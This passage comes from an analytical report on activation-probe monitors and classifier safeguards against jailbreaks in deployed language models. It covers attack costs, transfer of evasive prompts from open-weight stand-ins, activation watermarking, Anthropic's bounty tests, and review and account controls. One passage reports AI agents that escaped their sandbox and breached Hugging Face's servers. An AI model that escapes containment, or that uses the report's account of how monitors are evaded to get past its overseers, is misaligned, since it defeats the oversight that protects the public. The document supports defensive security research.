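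Results also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks in every domain.

FAR.AI tested whole systems, so its results can't isolate the performance of an activation monitor. No attacks succeeded on Claude Fable 5, but refusals or text filters may have stopped them, so this result doesn't measure how often Anthropic's probes miss attacks. The 18 successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show that a probe missed them either, since a monitor can flag an exchange without blocking it.

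### What the dollar figures mean

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyberattack domain alone.

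A real attacker may need only one jailbreak but will want to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about 100 requests in total. The expected cost is the product of four quantities:

- the price of one request,
- the average number of requests spent on each attack,
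- the average number of attacks tried before one passes,
- a correction for successful attacks that are near-copies of each other.

If one attack in ten passes the initial check, the check cuts the average number of requests per attack from 103 to about 18. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206 on Grok 4.5 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $954 and about $6,200 without the check. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings the team tried, but the dollar amounts depend on the method. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

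### What zero successes can show

For the two models with no successful attacks, the team could only estimate a lower bound. Suppose a share r of all possible random attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none of them is (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. Zero successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that r is below about 0.3%.

That still allows many jailbreaks, because 0.3% of more than 100 million possible combinations is more than 300,000. The 500 expert-guided attacks don't lower the limit, because they weren't a random sample of the combinations.

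The $14,200 comes from the same calculation. If r were 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to find an attack that works, and the team estimated what those attempts would cost. The result is a lower bound on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. At a rate of 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 attempts. The team gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, including Grok 4.5 on biological weapons, so the figure can't show which of those defences is strongest.

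Errors in the scoring probably made the models look somewhat safer than they are. The automated evaluator missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. On the other hand, the team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may be of little use to an attacker.

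The dollar figures leave out account closures. Trying 333 attacks on eight requests each takes about 2,700 requests. If an account lasts 15 attempts, as in the example with three flags, the search would use up about 180 accounts. For many attackers, that could be a bigger obstacle than $14,200. But FAR.AI also says in its announcement that the result is "not a certificate of safety", because skilled attackers who learn from each attempt could do better than random search.

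### Measuring an attacker's effort

Most studies report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, which treats all queries as if they took the same computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure computation instead. They add up the operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, gradient calculations and the judge. They plot the share of requests that have succeeded at each level of computation, and report the level at which that share reaches half.

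The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, show how much this can matter.

| Type of attack | Requests that succeed within ten steps | Computation to reach half (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, using the model's weights | 73% | 400 |
| A language model rewrites the prompt after each failure | 97% | 39 |
| Fixed templates | 94% | 23 |

The gradient-based attack used about 17 times as much computation as the templates to reach half, and still succeeded on fewer requests after ten steps. Each of its steps tests 128 candidate prompts, so counting only steps understates the computation it uses. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the computation needed 20-fold for the gradient-based attack but less than threefold for the templates.

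This fits Rando and colleagues' view that gradient-based search is inefficient against language models. But Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models, stopped after ten steps, and didn't include any attack designed around a particular defence. None of the attacks had to get past a monitor.

Computation also hardly limits someone attacking through an API, since a modern data-centre GPU performs 400 trillion operations in a few seconds. Flags limit that person more. On average, an attacker draws q/p flags before the first success, or 200 in the example with p = 0.001 and q = 0.2. If each account closes at three flags, the attacker needs about 67 accounts. A provider could make this calculation if robustness test results included the number of flags per success as well as the success rate, which isn't enough on its own.

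## Can an open-weight model stand in for the deployed one?

Attackers who practise on a deployed model get flagged and lose accounts. Nobody flags attempts on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, so an attacker might prepare a prompt on an open-weight model, using a probe they trained themselves, and send only the finished prompt to the deployed service. The prompt transfers if it also succeeds there. How often prompts transfer depends on how closely the open-weight model resembles the deployed one and how well the attacker's probe predicts the output of the provider's probe.

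### Two conditions at once

The same text has to draw a harmful answer from the deployed model and score below the threshold on a monitor the attacker has never seen. Let a be the share of prepared texts that meet the first condition and b the share that meet the second. The share that meets both is

ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where φ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose a is 30% and b is 40%.

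| Correlation φ | Texts that meet both conditions |
|---|---|
| −0.53 (the lowest possible) | 0% |
| −0.3 | 5% |
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.8 (the highest possible) | 30% |

The correlation φ could be negative or positive. A text that states its purpose plainly is more likely to get a specific answer if the model complies, but it is also more likely to raise the monitor's score, which makes φ negative. However, the model's refusals and the monitor may rely on the same information in the activations. A text that obscures its purpose would then avoid both refusal and detection, which makes φ positive.

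Research on jailbreaks usually reports only the first rate, and research on moving probes between models is relevant only to the second. Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer only if φ is 0.

### Why inputs transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) found that altered images that fooled one classifier often fooled others. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data for similar goals learn similar functions and make similar mistakes. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that text jailbreaks developed on open models could also work on commercial ones. But in 2024, two teams failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text.

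*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the attack acts. Suppose a text's activation is (3, 1) and the network's output weights are (2, −1), so the output is 5. A second network rotates both by 90 degrees, to (−1, 3) and (1, 2), and its output is also 5. The two networks give the same output for every text, so an attack that changes the text transfers perfectly, but one that changes the activations directly may not. Adding (−2, 1) to the activation lowers the first network's output by 5 and leaves the second's unchanged. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the size of such a change's effect falls to about 1% of the original on average, and the change is as likely to raise the output as to lower it.

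In the same example, suppose (2, −1) is a probe on the first network. The rotation makes a copy of it useless on the second network, where it gives −5 instead of 5. But a standard linear probe trained from scratch on the second network, with the same texts, would learn (1, 2) and give every text the same score as the original probe. A text that evades the original probe would also evade the new one, so a copied probe's failure is weak evidence that prompts won't transfer.

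Real networks differ by more than a rotation, and how well attacks transfer between them varies widely. Gupta and colleagues found that a single text attack developed on two models could succeed from 0% to 100% of the time on other models, though they didn't test monitors.

### The same model with a private probe

The closest stand-in is an exact copy. If a company hosts a public model unchanged, a prompt that gets harmful answers from a downloaded copy should get them about as often from the hosted model, and only the probe is unknown to the attacker.

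How much protection the unknown probe gives depends on how closely its scores track those of the attacker's probe. Ying and colleagues compared probes using variance-weighted cosine similarity, which equals the correlation between the probes' scores across texts. For illustration, suppose the scores of harmful texts follow bell curves on both probes, and the private threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations below the average harmful text. The attacker has a text that scores three standard deviations below average on their own probe.

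| Correlation between the probes' values | Chance that the private probe misses the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% |

A private probe helps only if its scores correlate weakly with those of probes others can train. The evidence suggests that they usually correlate strongly. In a test by Aremu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the probe's weights secret gave almost no protection. They tuned an automated attack against an independently trained probe. The secret probe, at a 1% false positive rate, then missed 93% of the harmful answers, up from 75% when the same kind of attack didn't account for the monitor.

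How a developer builds a probe affects how easily someone can reproduce its direction. One simple method subtracts the average activation of harmless texts from that of harmful ones. Ordinary training can instead give weight to coordinates that only cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two methods on probes for success at various tasks, building each probe five times from overlapping data. With ordinary training, the least similar pair of weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, while the difference between averages stayed at 0.99. If the same holds for harmful requests, an attacker with similar data could copy a difference-of-averages probe almost exactly.

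### A fine-tuned version

Many hosts modify the public model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the changed models' activations. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for at most 3.3% of probes. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of probes lost that much, and about one in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

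*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage. The study tested four base models, each with a chat successor and a reasoning successor. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the base model's probe lost at most 0.011 AUROC on them on one test set and 0.015 on another, and often gained. Much of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe doesn't measure.

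The two studies agree more than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts paired with safe ones that use the same alarming words. Duan tested probes for four tasks, and only 8% of those trained on XSTest lost 0.05 or more, compared with 36% of those trained on a broader set of harmful prompts and 57% of those that detect personal information. How well a probe survives fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what it detects.

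Even the cases where fine-tuning damaged a probe are weak evidence of protection against transfer. Duan used unlabelled texts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. So the information had mostly moved within the activations, as in the rotation example, and a newly trained probe would find it again. A host needs to retrain its probe after fine-tuning, but an attacker who practised on the original model may still have learned roughly what the new probe will miss.

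Thresholds are less predictable. In Tsatsos's study, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An attacker can't tell from the original model how far below the host's threshold a text will fall, so they would need a text that scores well below their own threshold.

Monitors that read the answer may be harder to imitate than monitors that read the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for who wrote a text carried over between base and fine-tuned models with little loss while the model was reading the text, but only partly at the point where the model forms its answer. In a small check by Duan, probes on the model's responses lost 0.08 of AUROC after fine-tuning, and probes on the prompt lost 0.03.

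### A model distilled from the target

If the deployed model is closed, an attacker can't start from its weights but can collect its answers through the API. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that distilling open models on harmless answers alone made their activations more similar to the teacher's and made jailbreaks more likely to work on both student and teacher.

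For each prompt, the similarity score compares two lists, one per model, of the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number of distinct prompts across the two. The largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the lists shared about 59 prompts on average instead of 44. That is a substantial change, but about 41 of the 100 neighbours still differed.

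None of this involved a monitor, and more similar neighbours don't guarantee similar probe scores. The reasoning models that Tsatsos tested were also distilled, but the study compared each student with the model it started from, not with its teacher, so it can't show whether probe scores on a student predict probe scores on the teacher, which is what an attacker would need.

### An unrelated model

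Independently trained models use different coordinates even when their activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

One way to transfer a probe between models is to describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference texts. These angles don't depend on a model's coordinate system, so a probe trained on them can run on any model that has processed the same reference texts. Across six open models, safety probes transferred this way kept about 85% of their above-chance AUROC. On one dataset, their AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on the target model itself.

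Results were worse for some models outside that group. On the same dataset, AUROC was 0.79 on OLMo 3, 0.63 on Gemma 3 and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, though these estimates are noisy because the models gave few unsafe answers. The losses were also larger at a fixed false positive rate, which matters more than AUROC for a deployed monitor. An API user couldn't use the method anyway, because it requires the deployed model's activations on the reference texts. The results do show that unrelated models often organise information about harm in similar ways.

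Researchers still dispute how similar models are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from the models' width and depth. After a correction for this, the models' representations still matched on which inputs are close neighbours, but the overall similarity largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the same match does not extend to the distances between inputs. A threshold is a cut-off on a distance, so two monitors could rank texts similarly and still flag different ones.

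Shared architecture also accounts for some of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, and the similarity between trained models was concentrated in the early stages, where they process the input. This is another reason to expect a monitor applied to the prompt to be easier to imitate than one applied to the answer.

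Aremu and colleagues tested both conditions of transfer at once, between unrelated models. They prepared attacks on Mistral-7B with their own version of a keyed monitor, then sent them unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, whose monitor had a different key. They used the same four attack families as in their earlier tests.

| Attack family | Harmful answer from the original Qwen model | Harmful and undetected on the monitored version |
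|---|---|---|
| A | 19.3% | 4.6% |
| B | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| C | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| D | 11.6% | 0.2% |

Fewer than half of the attacks got a harmful answer from the model, and fewer still also evaded the monitor. But the monitor involves fine-tuning the model, which may have made some harmful answers less likely, so detection may not explain the whole difference between the two rates. The team didn't run this test with an ordinary probe, which would probably have missed more attacks.

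### No test against a deployed monitor

None of these studies measured how many prompts developed on an open-weight stand-in evaded an activation monitor on a commercial service. The results for private probes come from a 7-billion-parameter research model, and the results for fine-tuned, distilled and unrelated models mostly concern similarity or detection.

Google's tests on Gemini come closest to measuring transfer, because they included some jailbreaks that researchers had found on other models. But nobody had designed those jailbreaks to evade a probe, so the probe's low miss rate on them is weak evidence of how it would perform against someone who had practised evading one. It is therefore unknown how often such prompts would transfer to closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

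### Does a small capability gap mean similar activations?

Open models are now nearly as capable as closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them on cyberattack tasks in July 2026. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In an earlier report, AISI put the gap in general performance at four to eight months.

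These figures measure how many tasks a model completes, and two models can complete the same tasks with very different activations. Probes can also transfer well between models that are far apart in capability. When Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe for correct answers to general-knowledge questions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, it reached an AUROC of 0.948, nearly as good as the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Safety probes transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, although probes for general-knowledge questions transferred to it very well. Shared training data and architecture may matter more for transfer than how capable the models are.

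The gap matters more for whether an attacker needs the deployed model at all. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models, and that a long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. But AISI warns against extending the results to other capabilities, so they don't show the size of the gap in biology or chemistry, which Anthropic's monitors are meant to cover.

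### Activation watermarking

An ordinary probe is easy to imitate because it finds a direction the model already uses. Activation watermarking, the keyed monitor of Aremu and colleagues, instead trains the model to use a direction the provider chose at random.

The provider starts with a secret key, a number that seeds a random generator. The generator produces a vector w as long as the activations at a chosen layer. Next, the provider fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless answers while keeping a frozen copy of the original. At each token t of an answer, c_t is the cosine similarity between the activation and w. For harmful answers, training minimises

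Σ_t (KL_t − λ r_t c_t)

and for harmless ones it minimises

Σ_t (KL_t + λ r_t c_t)

The term KL_t penalises the model for moving its next-token predictions away from those of the frozen copy. The second term pulls activations towards w when the answer is harmful and away from it otherwise, and λ sets how strongly. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 over the part of the answer that training uses. In a harmful answer, that part begins where a separate classifier first detects harm, so training skips the harmless opening.

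When the model is in use, the monitor calculates the similarity c_t for every token of the answer and takes a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight. If a four-token answer has similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the weighted average is 0.675/2.5 = 0.27, compared with a plain average of 0.20. The monitor flags the answer if the weighted average exceeds a threshold set on harmless answers.

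The main test assumes a no-box attacker, who knows the whole procedure but not the key and never sees the monitor's decisions. The table gives the miss rates for attack family C at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attacker practises on a substitute monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
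| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, with rates for individual pairs ranging from 24% to 59%. Practising against several keys at once didn't seem to help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded four versions of the monitor, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth, about the same as the 37% average. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

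The paper emphasises the 37%, but 68% is a fairer measure of the protection, because practising made the attacker worse off and a no-box attacker can choose not to practise. Watermarking still did better than the ordinary probe, whose worst result was 93%, but it missed most of the harmful answers from the better of the two attacks. The secret key removes the advantage of having a substitute, but it doesn't make the monitor good at recognising attacks it would have missed anyway.

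Fine-tuning took about four hours on one GPU and changed scores on seven benchmarks by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in coding. Fine-tuning a frontier model would take far more computation, and the provider would have to test the model again afterward.

The defence also depends on attackers learning nothing from the monitor, because visible blocks would let them test prompts against the real key. Someone who stole the fine-tuned weights could probably recover the direction, because harmful answers all shift the model's activations towards it. The method therefore best suits a company that hosts a modified version of an open-weight model, keeps the modified weights private and flags misuse without alerting the user.

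### Does retraining the probe do the same?

Retraining an ordinary probe takes much less compute than fine-tuning the model, so a provider might replace its probe every week and hope that old evasions stop working. The 93% miss rate suggests that this would achieve little by itself, because the attacker in that test practised on one probe and faced another, as an attacker would after a weekly replacement.

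Using several probes together has the same weakness. If a text had an independent 93% chance of evading each of ten probes, it would have only a 48% chance of evading all ten. But probes trained on similar data tend to miss the same texts, so the actual chance of evading all ten could be close to 93%. Ten probes also raise more false alarms than one.

Wehner and Fritz report a more encouraging result in a different setting. They fine-tuned a model with a penalty for activations that its probes classified as toxic, which lowered those probes' AUROC to between 0.942 and 0.958. New probes trained on the altered model reached 0.957 to 0.973. Those probes could learn from the altered model's activations, but a prompt that evades a monitor doesn't change the model, so training a new probe on the old data provides no information about that prompt.

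Retraining helps more if the new data include the attacks that got through, or if the new probe has a different design. Google's tests on reworded attacks suggest that changing the design can matter much more than changing the weights, though it may also raise more false alarms. Before switching, a provider can score known attacks with both the old probe and the new one. If the scores are highly correlated, the new probe will probably miss the same attacks.

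## What protection do deployed API systems keep?

On a commercial service, a probe is usually one of several defences. An attacker who evades it may still be blocked by a text classifier, or may later lose the account or find that the prompt has stopped working. Most of these measures don't rely on keeping the probe secret, so they offer some protection even if prompts prepared on an open-weight model transfer to the service. The most detailed public test of a complete system is Anthropic's study of its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

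### Anthropic's four systems

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, text classifiers trained on synthetic examples. A written list of rules, the "constitution", determines which examples count as harmful. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

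In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of that system and three successors. The "last-generation" system has one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one that checks only the answer. An answer that looks harmless alone can be clearly harmful when read with the question, so the second system replaces both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. This increased the compute needed for screening by 50%. To reduce it, the third system uses a small classifier to check all traffic and pass about 10% to a larger one. In the fourth, which the team calls production-grade, a linear probe checks the traffic first and passes on about 5.5%.

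Bounty participants attacked all four through an API, with these results.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
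| Small classifier, then large classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions, under the half-way rule for judging answers. Four of the 13 methods that worked on the oldest system got harmful answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the two methods that worked on the exchange classifier also got all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants found no method that got all eight on either of the other systems. The team estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found in it took 30 hours to find.

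The rate of 0.0051 per thousand measures how hard it is to find a method, not the chance that one attempt yields one harmful answer. Participants may well have obtained individual harmful answers that the count doesn't include.

### How strong is the evidence?

The fall from 0.0187 to 0.0051 is uncertain because the last row contains only one vulnerability. If the probe-based system were no better than the two-stage system before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none 48% of the time. If it were no better than the oldest system, the average would be 3.7, with one or none 12% of the time. The new system is probably more robust than the oldest one, but there is too little data to tell whether it is more robust than the two-stage one. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but people build on their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty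 is larger.

The reduction in computation is much clearer. The probe-based system needs about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage one, and Anthropic estimates its overhead at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, though far less than the 0.38% Anthropic reported for the original.

Besides the classifiers, other things changed between the tests, including the Claude model, of which there were three. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model matters much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they replaced half of the target questions and gave participants the old questions and scoring guides to practise on. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for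 methods that worked on every question. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the later systems are probably better than their rates suggest. But a newer model may refuse more requests even without a classifier, which would make the last system look better than it is.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers were volunteers competing for rewards. Volunteers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The volunteers' failure to find one in 198,000 attempts on the probe-based system is therefore weak evidence that such experts would also fail.

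Later results support this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matches its hundreds of bounty participants combined. It met the goal on 6 October. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the company ran an automated system on eight bounty challenges against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

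Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 fixed attacks, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to what a more skilled or better-equipped group will find.

### Why a probe and a text classifier do better together

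When the probe in the fourth system passes an exchange on, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it. The system then combines the two values, before applying σ:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe outputs 4, which strongly indicates harm, and the classifier outputs −3. The combined value is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85. This is above the cut-off of 0, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier scored it as harmless.

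Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a detector's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless exchanges and at 4 for harmful ones. A second detector is equally good. The provider averages the two values and sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The miss rate then depends on how strongly the two detectors' values correlate within the harmless exchanges and within the harmful ones.

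| Detectors | Correlation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | – | 18% |
| Two, averaged | 0.8 | 13% |
| Two, averaged | 0.5 | 6% |
| Two, averaged | 0 | 0.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured these correlations on attempted jailbreaks. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also lowered the miss rate much more than pairing the two text classifiers did, although the second text classifier takes far more compute to run than a probe.

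The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference presumably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the activations of the model that is about to answer, and that model has to interpret a disguised request correctly to give useful help with it. A smaller classifier might not be able to interpret the request at all. On the other hand, a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a classifier can process the context, which may be why it raised fewer false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

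The team chose each pair's weighting on the same data it used to measure the miss rate, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this can't explain much of the gain. Nobody designed the stored attacks to evade the combination, though, and an attacker who adapted to it might find exchanges that both detectors miss.

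Probes are not always harder to fool than text classifiers, although Anthropic also argues that they are, because a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output. Attackers with full access have evaded probes completely, and Google's probe missed more reworded attacks than its text classifiers did. Combining probes with text classifiers can still work even if probes are not the stronger detector, as long as the two fail on different exchanges.

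### A low threshold for escalation

If the probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a second check instead of blocking them, the provider can set its threshold much lower. In the invented example, a single detector that blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges misses 18% of harmful ones. If it instead escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges, it misses 0.8% of harmful ones, and the second check then clears nearly all of the harmless ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system refused fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

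An attacker therefore has to get a harmful exchange a lower probe score than about one in twenty ordinary exchanges receive, or get it past the combined score. Both are harder than staying below a strict blocking threshold.

If the probe scores an exchange low, the text classifier never runs on it, even if it would easily have detected the harm. A prompt tuned specifically against the probe might therefore get through. Running the text classifier on all traffic alongside the probe would probably catch some of these prompts, but it would also give up most of the compute that the probe saves.

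### Stopping an answer midway

The exchange classifiers check the prompt first, then check the answer in batches as the model writes it. A flag stops the answer at that point.

Stopping an answer when a check flags it denies the attacker the rest, so getting a full answer requires evading the monitor from the first sentence to the last. Users could still read a short dangerous passage before the next check. A provider could prevent this by holding back text until the check is done, but that would slow the service.

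### Giving away less

Besides flagging silently, a provider can deny an attacker feedback by giving a plausible but worse answer instead of a refusal.

Anthropic planned to do this on a small scale. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, according to the documents released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company would subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed to come from people developing rival frontier models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Customers who know that a service sometimes gives deliberately poor answers have reason to doubt all of its answers, which limits how widely a provider can use the method. Google's experiment with an automated attacker also suggests that some attackers do nearly as well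 without feedback.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request as dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user can see the switch. This shows an attacker that the request was blocked, but it inconveniences harmless users less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can accept more false alarms. SecurityWeek reports that at most 5% of early sessions triggered a switch. A session contains many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic refused in the earlier study, but Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

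### Finding what the monitor missed

Some checks run after the user has received the answer. They can reduce how long a successful evasion method keeps working, but they can't take back the information already given.

OpenAI's random review of 5% of unflagged activity, which covers its own AI agents, is one model for this. If someone uses the same undetected method 50 times, a 5% sample has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one of those exchanges. On a public service with ten million exchanges a day, 5% would mean 500,000 reviews a day. A 0.1% sample would require 10,000 reviews a day and have a 63% chance of including a method that people had used a thousand times. Random review works best against methods that many people share, which are also the most dangerous. It does little against a person who needs only one answer, and it depends on the reviewer recognising the harm.

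Anthropic also requires customers of Fable 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. When it learns of a new method, it can search past traffic for other people who used it. The company admits that the policy hurts its relations with customers, many of whom presumably expected it to keep less data when they chose the service.

How quickly people respond also matters. Business Today reports that OpenAI took the activity of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face and replayed it through its newer monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's servers. In a separate incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone began looking at it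 three minutes later. A company monitoring its own training runs can probably review alerts much faster than one monitoring hundreds of millions of customers.

### Accounts and identity

The bounty tests largely removed the risk of losing an account, which made the attackers' task easier than it would be on the public service. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something else. The 198,000 attempts on the probe-based system therefore drew at least 9,900 refusals. If Anthropic had closed each account at its third refusal, the same search would have used up at least 3,300 accounts.

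Attackers have gotten around simple restrictions on who can open an account. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that users in all five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report bypassed regional blocks.

Checking identities makes new accounts harder to get and lets a provider treat customers differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has different safeguards, and Anthropic controls access to it more tightly. If specialists with a good reason to ask dangerous-sounding questions have separate access, the provider can set stricter thresholds for everyone else without blocking as much valuable work.

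The risk then moves to the restricted version, because an attacker who gets a specialist's account or API key doesn't need to evade the stricter monitor. This can happen, as it did in April 2026 when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

The contractors' platforms also illustrate a more general lesson that the Anthropic team drew from its testing, which is that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges had run without biological classifiers, it also downgraded the verdict from its February risk report.

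### How quickly can a provider patch?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They point to methods that use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They disagree with Google, which has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

A quick patch keeps an attacker from using a successful method for long. But the patched classifier usually recognises only that method and close variants, so the attacker can search for another.

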